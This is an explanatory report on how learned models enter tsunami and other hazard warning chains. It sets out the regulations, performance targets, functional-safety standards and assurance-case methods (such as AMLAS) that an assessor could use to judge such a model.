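# Safety and reliability requirements for machine-learning models in public hazard warning systems

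## How public warnings are produced and where learned models enter

A public hazard warning system alerts people to a dangerous natural event, such as a tsunami, an earthquake, a flood or a storm, early enough for them to protect themselves. Sensors record movements of the ground, the sea or the air. A warning centre detects an event in those recordings, forecasts its effects and decides whether to warn. Authorities then pass the warning on, and the people at risk respond. The term warning chain covers all of these steps, including the public's response, because a correct forecast saves people only if it reaches them in time to act.

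Warning centres have long based their forecasts on physical equations, precomputed results and staff judgement. Research groups and weather services now also use learned models, whose forecasting rules come from data or simulations instead of written physical equations. During training, a program compares the model's outputs with known outcomes, such as the wave heights that followed a set of earthquakes, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the two are close. A model can do well on its training examples and badly on others, so developers set some examples aside as a test set and measure the model's errors on those. Because large tsunamis are too rare to supply enough examples, developers rely on scenario sets, which are collections of simulated events.

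A miss is a dangerous event for which the warning never comes, comes too late, or is for far too small a wave. A false alarm is a warning of a dangerous event that does not happen. False alarms also cost money. Kadri, Abdolali and Filimonov, in *GREAT v1.0*, estimate that 75 per cent of the tsunami warnings that led to evacuations since the 1950s were false, and put the losses from one evacuation of Honolulu in 1986 at more than 30 million US dollars. Lead time is the time between the warning and the arrival of the hazard. Forecasters often show how uncertain a forecast is by computing an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same event that start from slightly different data or assumptions. If 30 of 100 such forecasts put the wave above one metre, the simplest reading is a 30 per cent chance of a wave that high.

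### From the earthquake to the evacuation

An earthquake close to the coast is the hardest case for a tsunami centre, because the wave can reach land within minutes. Seismic data arrive first, since vibrations cross rock far faster than a tsunami crosses water, and software uses them to estimate the earthquake's location, depth and magnitude. According to UCAR, an American university consortium that trains forecasters, the location and depth show whether the earthquake was under or near the sea and shallow enough to shift the seabed. UCAR's *Tsunami Warning Center Reference Guide* sets a target of about three minutes from a local earthquake to the warning, and about ten minutes for tsunamis from far away.

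The first tsunami warning goes out before anyone has measured the wave, so the forecast depends on quick and uncertain estimates of the earthquake, according to *Dynamic management of uncertainty in rapid tsunami forecasting* (2025). The Japan Meteorological Agency, which issues Japan's tsunami warnings, saves time by running its wave simulations in advance. Its database holds about 100,000 earthquake scenarios, according to *Japanese Tsunami Early Warning System and the Information Delivery*. After a real earthquake, the system finds the scenario that matches best and takes from it a wave height for each of 66 stretches of coast, as described in the agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013). Ozaki, of the same agency, recalls that in the early years after 1952, operators wrote bulletins by hand and needed about 20 minutes. The database cut this to about three minutes in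 1999, and data from earthquake early warning have since cut the fastest cases to about two.

This first message does not use sea-level measurements. When the Japan Meteorological Agency began renewing its ageing tide stations in October 2025, 18 observation points faced periods without data. The agency's public notice about the work, *津波観測施設の更新作業に伴う影響について* (2025), explains that the timing and content of first warnings would not change, because the agency bases them on seismometers.

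The quick magnitude estimate is the weak point because it can be too low for the largest earthquakes. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency, it is based on seismic waves with periods of up to about five seconds, which hardly grow with the size of the earthquake above magnitude 8. This is why the first warning of March 2011 understated the tsunami. Moment magnitude, which also works for the largest earthquakes, requires ten minutes of recordings and is ready after about fifteen minutes. If the agency suspects the quick estimate is too low, it now assumes the largest earthquake it expects in the area and corrects the warning later.

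The database may also lack scenarios for the type of earthquake that occurs. *Modification of the Pre-computed Tsunami Database for Real-time Tsunami Forecasting* (Hayashi, Kiyomoto and colleagues, 2024) describes an earthquake off Fukushima in November 2016 in which the crust pulled apart, while the stored scenarios for that region assumed compression. The agency changed the database afterwards. A learned model trained on the same scenarios would have had the same gap.

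Warning centres next measure the wave itself. Weinstein's *PTWC Operations, Systems and Procedures Manual* describes how a pressure sensor on the seabed detects the passing tsunami and sends a sound signal to a buoy, which relays it to the centre by satellite. Japan also uses cabled seabed sensors, buoys that track their own height by satellite, and coastal tide gauges to correct the first estimate. How much these instruments help depends on where they are. For example, a gauge on the far side of the earthquake from a coastal town gives that town no lead time.

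The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (PTWC) in Hawaii serves countries all around the ocean and works to a slightly longer timetable. According to *PTWC Enhanced Products* (Kong and Wang, 2025), alarms sound one to three minutes after an earthquake, duty analysts finish a preliminary estimate of location, depth and magnitude after two to six minutes, and the center sends its first message after five to eight. Wave height forecasts follow between about ten minutes and an hour after the earthquake. The paper's sample messages show how much can change between the first message and a forecast. The first, sent five minutes after the earthquake, gives a magnitude of 8.2 and lists coasts that waves could reach within three hours. Twenty minutes later, the magnitude is 9.0 and waves of more than three metres are forecast for some coasts.

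The decision usually follows a table. In the guidance that Kong and Wang give to national centres, a wave forecast to reach at least one metre at the coast in less than three hours means a warning and an evacuation. A forecast between 0.3 and 1 metre means the lower alert level, "Advisory", for which the authorities clear only beaches, harbours and low-lying shores. An error of 20 centimetres makes no difference to the decision when the forecast is two metres, but it can change whether a town evacuates when the forecast is 0.9 metres. A model's average error in centimetres does not show how its errors affect these decisions.

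The centre that computes the forecast often has no power to order an evacuation. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sends its messages to national authorities, who set the alert level for their own coasts. In Japan the warning passes through the prefectures, the fire service and the police to the municipalities. StrettoWeb's *Terremoto di magnitudo 6.3 e tsunami nello Stretto di Messina* (2026) describes an exercise in Messina in October 2026 that rehearsed the whole warning process for an imaginary magnitude 6.3 earthquake in the strait. The Italian tsunami centre analysed the seismic data, assessed the danger and sent the messages, while the civil authorities were responsible for protecting the population. Pupils of a nautical school near the harbour practised vertical evacuation, climbing to a refuge about eight metres above the sea instead of running inland.

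Where a tsunami would arrive in less than 30 to 45 minutes, Kong and Wang put public education ahead of official messages, so that people respond to natural signs, such as strong shaking, and leave without waiting for a warning. This limits the value of a faster model. Japan already gets a forecast within three minutes from a database lookup, and a learned model that runs in one second would save very little of that time. To be useful, the model has to produce a better forecast or correct a bad one earlier.

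### Hazards with more or less time

An earthquake early warning has to arrive before the strong shaking, which leaves only seconds, so software sends it without waiting for a person. The warning still comes too late in a "blind zone" close to the epicentre. Designers can let a single station trigger the alert or compare signals from several stations first, a choice on the agenda of a Rome workshop reported in insalutenews.it's *Allerta sismica precoce, workshop internazionale all'INGV* (2026). Relying on one station is faster, but a fault in that station can then cause a false alarm. Floods on large rivers and many storms allow hours or days, so forecasters can compare several models, wait for the next run and ask a colleague. They also find out within days whether a forecast was right, so a learned weather model builds up a track record faster than a tsunami model, which may go years without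 a dangerous event to test it.

### Four jobs for a learned model

Detecting a signal is the most established of these jobs. The United States Geological Survey has used deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) since 2021 to time the arrival of seismic waves, identify their types and estimate the distance to the earthquake, according to *AI時代における気象業務* (2026), a Japan Meteorological Agency briefing for a government advisory council. The Japanese agency uses a trained model to check whether recordings from some of its early-warning stations are usable. It is also developing a model that separates earthquakes from noise. On data from the 2024 Noto earthquake, this model reduced the number of earthquakes that the automatic system located outside the active area.

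Kadri and colleagues want to detect tsunamis by sound. An undersea earthquake compresses the water, and the resulting sound waves travel much faster than the tsunami. Their software, GREAT, includes a classifier that sorts earthquakes by whether the seabed moved vertically, the motion most likely to raise a tsunami. Its developers had 201 recordings, of which they set aside a tenth for checks during development and another tenth for testing. The classifier reached an accuracy of over 70 per cent. A tenth of 201 is about twenty recordings, so a single error on the test set moves the score by about five percentage points. These results justify more research, but a warning centre would need far more evidence before relying on the classifier.

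A learned model can also replace a slow physical simulation. This approach is most advanced in weather forecasting. *Artificial intelligence*, from the United Nations' World Meteorological Organization (WMO), explains that learned weather models train mainly on reanalyses (reconstructions of past weather that combine old observations with a physical model) and that, once trained, they often need far less computing power than the physical model. This allows more frequent forecasts and larger ensembles. However, the learned model can inherit any systematic error in the simulation it imitates, and comparing the two will not reveal that error.

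A model can forecast wave height or flooded area directly from sensor recordings, without a separate estimate of the earthquake's magnitude. The Optimist Daily, a popular news site, reports that several Japanese research institutes ran 20,000 detailed tsunami scenarios on the Fugaku supercomputer and trained a model on the results, which included simulated offshore waveforms. This approach is attractive because rapid magnitude estimates can be badly misleading. However, an analyst who distrusts a magnitude estimate can compare it with others, while a model that goes straight from waveform to flood map produces no intermediate estimate to check.

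The remaining job is to draft messages and choose who should receive them. WMO mentions warnings in several languages and more accessible formats as possible uses of learned models. Generative models can produce fluent but wrong text, a risk the Japan Meteorological Agency lists in its briefing. A wrong place name in an evacuation order may be as harmful as a wrong wave height. Kong and Wang advise centres to prepare templates whose basic wording never changes, so that duty staff fill in only the details of the event. To be worth using, a language model would have to do better than these templates under time pressure.

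### Advisory and automatic use

An assessor, who decides whether a model may support warnings, needs to know who or what acts on its output. In advisory use (unrelated to the alert level called "Advisory"), an analyst considers the output alongside other evidence and decides whether to issue a warning. In automatic use, the output triggers the warning without human review.

GUARDIAN, an experimental system that NASA is developing at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, is an example of advisory use. Earthquakes and tsunamis push up large amounts of air, creating pressure waves that reach the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and slightly disturb the radio signals of navigation satellites. GUARDIAN searches for these disturbances in data from more than 350 ground stations around the Pacific. On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka in eastern Russia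 sent a tsunami across the ocean. GUARDIAN's detection algorithms picked up the first signs after eight minutes. The system later flagged a wave off the Hawaiian island of Kauai about 32 minutes before it made landfall and tide gauges recorded it.

Eight minutes is later than Japan's usual first warning and no earlier than PTWC's first message, so GUARDIAN would contribute by confirming that a wave exists, especially in the wide gaps between seabed sensors. The 32-minute lead is over the wave's arrival at the shore and its tide gauges, not over the official warning. Volcanic eruptions, missile tests and returning spacecraft can disturb the same signals, and one well-observed tsunami is not enough to establish how often the system would raise a false alarm. For now, NASA considers it best suited to analysts trained to interpret its findings.

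When a model's output is used automatically, every miss and false alarm affects the public directly, so the evidence must cover the model on its own, in all the conditions in which it will run. When the model advises an analyst, the evidence must cover the two together, because the analyst cannot be assumed to catch the model's errors. The Japan Meteorological Agency lists automation bias among the risks, meaning that people come to trust a machine's judgement and neglect their own checks. If a model has been right for years, an analyst with three minutes to decide may approve its output without examining it closely. A reassuring output is the most dangerous kind, because it can lead the analyst to hold back a warning.

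Some uses fall between the two. The Japanese station check sends no warnings, but it removes seismometers from the early-warning system and restores them without a person approving each change. A wrong exclusion could delay an alert. Kong and Wang want any automated messaging process to include a review before sending and an option for manual entry.

### What is in use in late 2026

Learned models are already part of daily weather forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run one alongside its physical model since February 2025, the American weather and ocean agency NOAA has done the same since December 2025, and forecasters consult both kinds of model together, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency. The Japanese agency's own tests show why forecasters use both. Publicly available learned models placed typhoon centres more accurately than its global physical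 model up to five days ahead, but they often underestimated the storms' strength, which matters for a warning at least as much as the track.

Shorter-range work is less mature. WMO reports that many learned models for nowcasting, which covers the next minutes to hours, are still in testing or pilot use. For river floods, WMO has carried out a pilot study with Google and the national services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Viet Nam, and a five-year project with South Korean support began in May 2026. Forecasters in Malawi produce forecasts with learned models and compare them with their existing ones. WMO's *Fostering global cooperation on AI for early warning systems* (2026) stresses that national services remain the authoritative source of warnings.

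Tsunami centres have moved more slowly. The Japan Meteorological Agency has used older kinds of machine learning since the 1970s, but in June 2026 it described deep learning as still at the research and development stage in its work, apart from the station check. Its planned uses include typhoon analysis and volcano cameras, but not tsunami forecasting. In a related experiment at its research institute, Minami, Tsushima and Hayashi (2026) apply deep learning to coastal footage in *Automatic Extraction of Tsunami Water-Level Time Series from Coastal Video Data*. Tohoku University and the technology group SoftBank are training a generative model on disaster archives and tsunami simulations, and development is expected to take three years (Jiji Press, *Tohoku Univ., SoftBank to Develop Disaster Prevention AI*, 2026). Kong and Wang describe automatic and interactive analysis by duty staff at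 PTWC and mention no learned model.

On 5 October 2026, Italy's tsunami warning centre replaced its decision matrix with Probabilistic Tsunami Forecasting (PTF). PTF combines the first seismic data with existing knowledge of the region's faults to calculate how likely a tsunami is to exceed given intensities at fixed points along the Mediterranean coast. It simulates the waves with numerical code run on graphics processors. PTF is not a learned method, although it won a prize for the use of "HPC-AI" (supercomputing and artificial intelligence). In Adnkronos' *Operativo il sistema PTF dell'INGV* (2026), Manuela Volpe, one of the method's creators, speaks of the move to artificial intelligence as still to come.

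PTF had its first real event on 23 October, an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 in the southern Tyrrhenian Sea. MeteoWeb's *Terremoto nel Tirreno* (2026) reports that the centre issued an information message at 12:23, raised the alert to "Advisory" at 12:29 for a possible wave of less than 50 centimetres, and cancelled it at 13:22, after two tide gauges had shown no tsunami. The centre's experts called the event a test that the system had passed very well, but under a strict count it would be a false alarm. Both judgements are fair, because nobody could have known at 12:29 that no tsunami would arrive. An assessor therefore has to decide before any trial which judgement will count.

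None of the three centres, in Japan, Italy and Hawaii, describes using a learned tsunami forecast in operation. An assessor of such a model there would have simulations and recordings of past events to work with, but no record of the model in service. Practice may differ at other centres, including those run by Indonesia, India and Chile.

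## Finding the rules and standards that apply

There appears to be no published standard for certifying learned models for hazard warning. An assessor has to piece the requirements together from documents written for other purposes: regulations for weather services, targets for tsunami centres, general rules on artificial intelligence (AI) and engineering standards for industrial safety equipment. For each one, the assessor needs to know who must follow it and whether a test could show that a model breaks it. Such a test is possible if a rule requires the forecast wave height to be within a factor of two of the measured height, but not if it requires forecasts to be "reliable" without specifying how reliable.

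### WMO's regulations on warning services

WMO's Technical Regulations bind its Members, which are states and territories, and not the companies or research groups that build models. They contain standard practices, which Members must follow, and recommended practices, which WMO urges them to follow. WMO's *Technical Regulations* (2023) print the standard practices in bold. Under the general provisions of an older edition, a Member that lodges a "specific deviation" from a standard practice with WMO does not have to apply it.

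In October 2025 an extraordinary session of the World Meteorological Congress, in which all Members sit, added a Section 6 on early warning services to the WMO Technical Regulations. According to WMO (2025), a list of the session's documents, the section is meant to set minimum common requirements while avoiding conflict with national law. In *Endorsement of Early Warning Services Technical Regulations by the World Meteorological Congress*, the Secretary-General (Saulo, 2026) writes that it covers meteorological, hydrological, climatological and "related environmental hazards". The Congress also wanted to protect the role of national services as the official voice, so a company does not gain the right to warn the public by having a better flood model.

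Whether Section 6 applies to a tsunami centre depends on the country. Saulo's letter does not mention earthquakes or tsunamis. In Japan the weather service also issues tsunami warnings, but in Italy a geophysics institute does. An assessor there would have to ask the government whether it applies the section to that institute.

An assessor can most easily test the parts of the section that concern the message. Saulo describes two tools as integral to the new rules: the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard digital format for alerts, and the Register of Alerting Authorities, a list of the bodies entitled to issue them. In August 2026, WMO (2026) asked Members to implement the format and to enter their official warning providers for each hazard in the register. An assessor can check in minutes whether a message is valid in that format and whether its sender is on the register, but these checks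 don't show that the forecast is right.

More detailed advice is still to come. According to WMO's *Report of the SERCOM Management Group* (2026), the Congress asked SERCOM, the WMO commission for services, to write a Guide on Early Warning Services and accompanying training material. SERCOM can approve a guide on its own, while the Congress must approve changes to the two higher tiers of the rulebook. The guide will therefore be advisory rather than binding for centres.

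### WMO's position on AI

The same Congress decided to build AI into WMO's worldwide network of forecasting centres. According to WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025), the resolution recognises "considerable challenges" in using AI to forecast local high-impact weather and hydrological processes, and requires that these be addressed, tested and demonstrated for operational use. It does not specify which tests to use or what results would be good enough.

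The Congress also adopted a call for public bodies, companies and universities to work together on AI, which WMO (2025) released that November. The call creates no duties, but it includes the principle that AI must complement existing forecasting methods and not replace them. An assessor can check whether the centre still runs its established method and whether staff can switch back to it during an event. If they cannot, the model has replaced the old method, regardless of how the project documents describe it.

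As of July 2026, WMO described rigorous verification as essential before any AI product goes into operation. Its expert bodies are working out how to compare AI-based, physics-based and hybrid systems on forecast skill, physical consistency, robustness, and performance across regions and events. These criteria make a reasonable checklist for a test plan, but they don't set a minimum level of skill or specify how rare an event the tests must include. WMO also holds human experts responsible for evaluating the output, so a centre cannot blame its software for a missed flood.

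National services know that this guidance is limited. WMO held ten workshops in 2025 for representatives of 131 Members, and it reports that help with integrating AI was among their main requests. WMO is also working on international standards with the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, in an initiative on AI and natural hazards that held its third meeting in December 2025. The initiative aims for trustworthy, safe and interoperable systems, and may eventually produce the missing standard.

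### Performance targets for tsunami centres

The most useful numerical targets are those for tsunami warning. UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (IOC) coordinates four regional warning systems, in the Pacific, the Indian Ocean, the Caribbean, and the north-eastern Atlantic with the Mediterranean. In each, one or more tsunami service providers, such as the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (PTWC), advise the national centres. IOC's *Tsunami Watch Operations* (2025), a draft revision of a 2016 document, sets targets for both the providers and the national centres.

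| Indicator | Target in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| First message from a service provider | 10 minutes after the earthquake |
| First quantitative threat assessment | 20 minutes after the earthquake |
| Earthquake magnitude, depth and location | Within 0.3 units, 30 km and 30 km of the later US Geological Survey values |
| Forecast wave amplitude | Within a factor of 2 of sea-level gauges |
| Forecast arrival time | Within 5 per cent of the total travel time |
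| False or incorrect messages | 0 |
| Service provider in operation | 99 per cent |
| National warning | Under 10 minutes for a local tsunami, 30 for a regional one |

These targets are not legally binding. The draft describes them as "representative targets" that each regional group can adjust, and IOC described the values in the 2016 edition as "only indicative" and the whole document as broad guidance. IOC published the final revision, *Tsunami Watch Operations*, in February 2026, and an assessor should take the values for a formal requirement from that edition.

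A learned model could meet the amplitude target and still leave people in danger. If it forecasts 0.9 metres and the gauge later records 1.7, the forecast passes because it is within a factor of two. But under Kong and Wang's table, the forecast leads only to an Advisory, while the real wave could require an evacuation. Any centre that adopts the factor of two should add a separate limit on errors that put the forecast below a decision threshold when the real wave is above it.

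The 2025 draft also changes the centre's detection target, from 100 per cent of tsunamis above the threat threshold in 2016 to 100 per cent of earthquakes above the magnitude at which a threat message is due. Performance against the new target is easier to measure because large earthquakes are far more common than dangerous tsunamis, but a centre could meet it and still underestimate the waves from one of those earthquakes. The 2016 wording is therefore the better requirement for a learned tsunami model.

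The target of zero false or incorrect messages is usable only once "false or incorrect" is defined. According to the draft, first messages are based on cautious thresholds, and centres sometimes withdraw them when no significant wave appears. The draft seems to treat these withdrawn messages as a limit of the method and to use "false or incorrect" only for messages sent by mistake or containing wrong information. On that reading, the Italian alert of 23 October would not count as false or incorrect.

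Small differences in definition can also distort a comparison between a model and a gauge. Under the IOC draft, centres report wave amplitude without the tide, and they may measure it as the largest peak or trough, or as half the height between a neighbouring peak and trough. If a developer trains a model on one of these measures and a tester scores it against another, some of the apparent error will come from the difference in definition. The national centre adds the tide back when it decides on a warning, because the same wave does more harm at high water.

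Two further limits matter for learned models. First, the IOC targets apply only to tsunamis from earthquakes, although landslides and volcanoes also cause them, as the eruption of Hunga Tonga did in January 2022. IOC's *Global Tsunami Performance Monitoring Framework* (2021) sets a goal of effective warnings "for all tsunami sources", but it has no numerical test of a forecast. If a developer has trained a model only on earthquakes, the developer must state this in the model's declared input range, which is the written limits of events, sensor states and noise within which the developer has tested the model and a centre may use it. Second, the IOC draft provides for forecasts from precomputed scenarios or from models run in real time, and its list of required capabilities does not mention learned models. The responsible task team's agenda for 6 March 2026, in IOC (2026), did include twenty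 minutes on underwater sound and AI, with Kadri as the speaker.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding law, and its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its use is listed in Annex III. Annex III does not list public hazard warning. Its closest entries are AI that sorts emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching emergency services, and AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

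A tsunami forecast for a town is therefore probably not high-risk, but that can change with how the forecast is used. If an alert from a machine-learning earthquake model automatically closes the valves of a gas network, the operator could well be using the model as a safety component in the supply of gas, even though the same model sends an ordinary warning to everyone else. A dispatch centre that uses a machine-learning flood forecast to help rank rescue calls would raise a similar question. An assessor should list every automatic action that depends on the model's output before concluding that Annex III does not apply.

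Some learned models may fall outside the Act. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 on what counts as an AI system exclude certain uses of machine learning that only speed up established physical simulations. Their example is the use of machine learning to approximate cloud processes inside a conventional weather model. A network that turns offshore waveforms directly into a flood map would be hard to fit into this exception because it replaces the physical calculation.

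It is odd that strict legal duties apply to a system for ranking ambulance calls but not to a model that could hold back an evacuation order. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the areas already listed, so hazard warning would have to fit under a heading such as essential public services. Until the Commission adds it, a warning centre can adopt the high-risk requirements voluntarily, and Article 15 is the one most worth adopting.

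Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its surroundings. Under the Act, redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, is one way to achieve this. The system must also withstand deliberate attacks, such as manipulated training data or inputs designed to cause a mistake.

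Article 15 of the EU AI Act gives no figures, and the meaning of "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" depends on how the system is used. An assessor can use the article to identify the evidence needed: a declared accuracy, a test with faulty inputs, a working backup and a security test. If a seabed sensor fails, for example, that is a fault in the system's surroundings, and the warning centre still has to decide how large a change in the forecast it will tolerate.

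The amending law known as the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 50 contains a separate duty that affects written warnings. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A centre that uses a language model to draft its bulletins can comply by having the duty officer approve each one, which is good practice in any case.

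### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

American federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued in April 2025. It is an executive instruction that binds agencies but gives the public no right to sue. Under the memorandum, AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. AI can count as high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

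The memorandum fits hazard warning better than Annex III because it starts from the effect of the decision. In the first minutes after a nearby earthquake, a learned forecast might be the only estimate of wave height that an analyst has, and it would then clearly be a principal basis for the warning. An hour later, with several gauges reporting, the same forecast might be one piece of evidence among many. The classification should be based on the moment when the warning depends most on the forecast.

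Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data quality and possible harm. An independent reviewer inside the agency examines the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system in service, train its operators, and provide human oversight with a suitable fail-safe. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. These requirements again set no numerical threshold, but an assessor can ask for the test report, the assessment and the signature, and if any of them is missing, the agency has clearly failed to comply.

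The two agencies that matter most here are NOAA, which runs PTWC and belongs to the Department of Commerce, and the Geological Survey, which belongs to the Department of the Interior. The memorandum requires each department to publish a compliance plan, which describes how the department decides what is high-impact. Departments also publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI, which is more useful for assessing a single model because it should show how the agency has classified that model. If the inventory lists a warning model as "not high-impact", the assessor should ask for the written reasons and check whether they still hold in the first minutes of an event.

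### Integrity levels from functional safety

Neither the laws nor the guidance gives a number for how often a warning model may fail. Engineers who protect people from machinery have had such numbers for decades. Their basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, on the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. It covers equipment that must act correctly when something dangerous happens, such as a circuit that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

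IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, each level limits the average probability of failure on demand, meaning the probability that the function fails when it should act. For a function that has to act more often or continuously, each level limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
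|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Dangerous tsunamis reach any one coast far less than once a year, so the middle column applies to tsunami warnings. An earthquake warning service for a whole seismically active country may have several demands a year, which would put it in the right-hand column.

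The most useful idea to borrow is that the SIL limit on failure probability applies to the whole function, from sensor to action, rather than to one component. A provider that just meets the IOC availability target of 99 per cent is out of service for about three and a half days a year. If tsunamis arrive independently of outages, the probability that one arrives during an outage is 0.01, which reaches the SIL 2 limit before any model errors are counted. The real probability could be higher, because a large earthquake can itself cut power and communications. The IOC draft recommends a second centre that can take over during an outage, which would reduce this risk in a way that improving the model cannot.

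The standard fits learned models badly in other ways. Its failure probabilities come mainly from hardware that wears out or breaks at random, whereas a model that misjudges a certain kind of earthquake will misjudge it every time. The standard deals with such systematic faults through strict methods of design, review and testing, most of which assume that engineers can trace each line of code back to a written requirement. Engineers cannot do this for the millions of fitted numbers in a neural network. The part on software also advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. This advice covers one narrow technique, not all learned models, but it shows that the standard was written with little thought for them.

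Industrial equipment usually has a safe state. If there is doubt about whether a press is safe to run, its controller can stop it, and only some production is lost. A warning centre has no equivalent safe state, because staying silent may leave people on the beach, while a false alarm may send thousands onto the roads and weaken their response to the next warning. The centre therefore needs separate limits for misses and false alarms. It also needs to define where the safety function ends, since no integrity level can cover whether people leave their homes when the siren sounds.

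A supplier may offer a forecasting system that runs on SIL 2 certified hardware. The certificate would be evidence that the computer responds when called, but not that the forecast is correct. A SIL label on the model itself would be misleading. A target for the whole warning function is still worth adopting, and a centre would then need to calculate the share of it that the model may use.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

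ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is meant to connect functional safety with AI. As a technical report, it provides information but no requirements, so no model can comply with it or be certified to it. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers technology for which existing safety standards are enough. Class II covers technology that those standards don't fully address, but for which developers can identify the necessary properties and methods to achieve them. For Class III, no such set of methods is known. A neural network for tsunami forecasting would belong in Class II at best, and only if its developers can identify a substitute for the line-by-line review expected under IEC 61508.

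The report also grades how AI is used, and these grades apply well to warning systems. At level A1, the AI is part of the safety system and can make the decision automatically. At A2, it is part of the system, for example to diagnose faults, but cannot make the decision automatically. Levels B1 and B2 are for AI that engineers use only during development. At C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At D, engineers have separated the AI from the safety function well enough to prevent this.

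A learned model that triggers a siren would be at A1. One that helps to fill a database of scenarios before any earthquake happens would be at B. Shadow running, in which a model works on live data without influencing warnings, would be at D only if the duty analyst cannot see the output, because output on a control-room screen can sway the decision. An assessor should place an advisory model at A1, rather than A2, unless the centre can show that its analysts catch the model's errors. Although a person makes the decision, automation bias can make the model's output decisive in practice.

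The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, roughly their ability to keep performing when conditions change. Part 1 (2021) is an overview that groups the methods into statistical tests, practical trials and mathematical proof (formal methods). Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods. A developer defines a range of possible inputs and tries to prove that the output stays within stated limits for all of them. For a warning model, the developer might try to prove that an error of up to two centimetres at any seabed sensor cannot move the forecast from above one metre to below it.

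This way of writing a requirement can be applied directly to warning systems. The developer has to state the range of inputs, the permitted change in the output and the method of checking. The series does not supply the values, which depend on local facts such as how noisy a centre's pressure sensors are and whether a missing buoy is more likely than a drifting one. Robustness also does not make a forecast correct. A model that always forecasts 20 centimetres is robust to sensor noise but would miss every dangerous tsunami.

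### AMLAS and the structure of an assurance case

Because so few requirements apply, a centre has to argue for its model on its merits. Safety engineers do this with an assurance case, a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim and the context in which it should hold. The writers then divide the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test report, an analysis or a record to support it. They also list their assumptions. Many draw the result as a diagram, so that a reader can follow each branch from the main claim to the evidence and see where evidence is missing.

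For a tsunami model, the top claim might be "Within its declared input range, the model is accurate enough to support the choice between an advisory and a warning for this coast." One branch would contain the argument that the declared range includes the earthquakes that threaten the coast. Others would cover the errors on independent test events, the effect of lost sensors, and the handover to the fallback, the method that takes over when the centre rejects the model's output or does not receive it. If the only evidence for "independent test events" is more simulations from the program that produced the training data, a reviewer can quickly identify that weakness and reject that part of the argument.

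The most complete published method for building such a case for machine learning is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson, Picardi et al., 2021) describes six stages, each with its own part of the argument and list of documents. The developers first describe the component's role in the larger system and the safety requirements it has to meet. In the second stage, they translate these into requirements for the model's performance and robustness. The third stage covers the data, and the fourth covers training and the choice of model. In the fifth, testers verify the model on data that the development team has not used. In the last, the developers integrate the model into the real system, with checks for inputs it cannot handle. If they find a problem at any stage, they go back to an earlier one.

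Most of this applies to hazard warning with little change. AMLAS requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and writing down what "complete" means can expose a gap before a hazardous event occurs. For example, if the scenario set had been required to contain each kind of fault movement known or suspected in a region, a reviewer would have asked for the kind that Japan's database lacked before the Fukushima earthquake of 2016.

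The verification stage is harder to apply to tsunami warning. York's method suits cars and robots because engineers can record new examples of the situations that matter, but they cannot record tsunamis from magnitude 9 earthquakes on demand. Even if a tsunami developer keeps the verification scenarios secret from the training team, both sets may come from the same simulator and share any error in its physics. Recordings of real events, or scenarios from a different simulation code, would be better evidence, even in small numbers.

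AMLAS also starts from safety requirements that others have already set for the whole system. Few warning centres have written numerical ones, such as "the forecast shall be too low to trigger a needed evacuation in no more than one in N dangerous events". Without such a requirement, the first stage lacks the input it needs, and even a thorough safety case can prove the wrong thing. The method does not specify how much evidence is enough, so whoever signs the approval has to decide.

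### Instruments, their force and the evidence to collect

| Instrument | Legal force | Requirement for a warning model | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMO Technical Regulations, Section 6 | Binds Members for standard practices, with deviations possible; recommended practices advise | Alerts in the standard format from a registered authority | Valid test message; entry in the register |
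| WMO decisions and guidance on AI | Policy and advice | Verification before operational use; AI complements existing methods; people stay responsible | Verification report; a working established method; named responsible staff |
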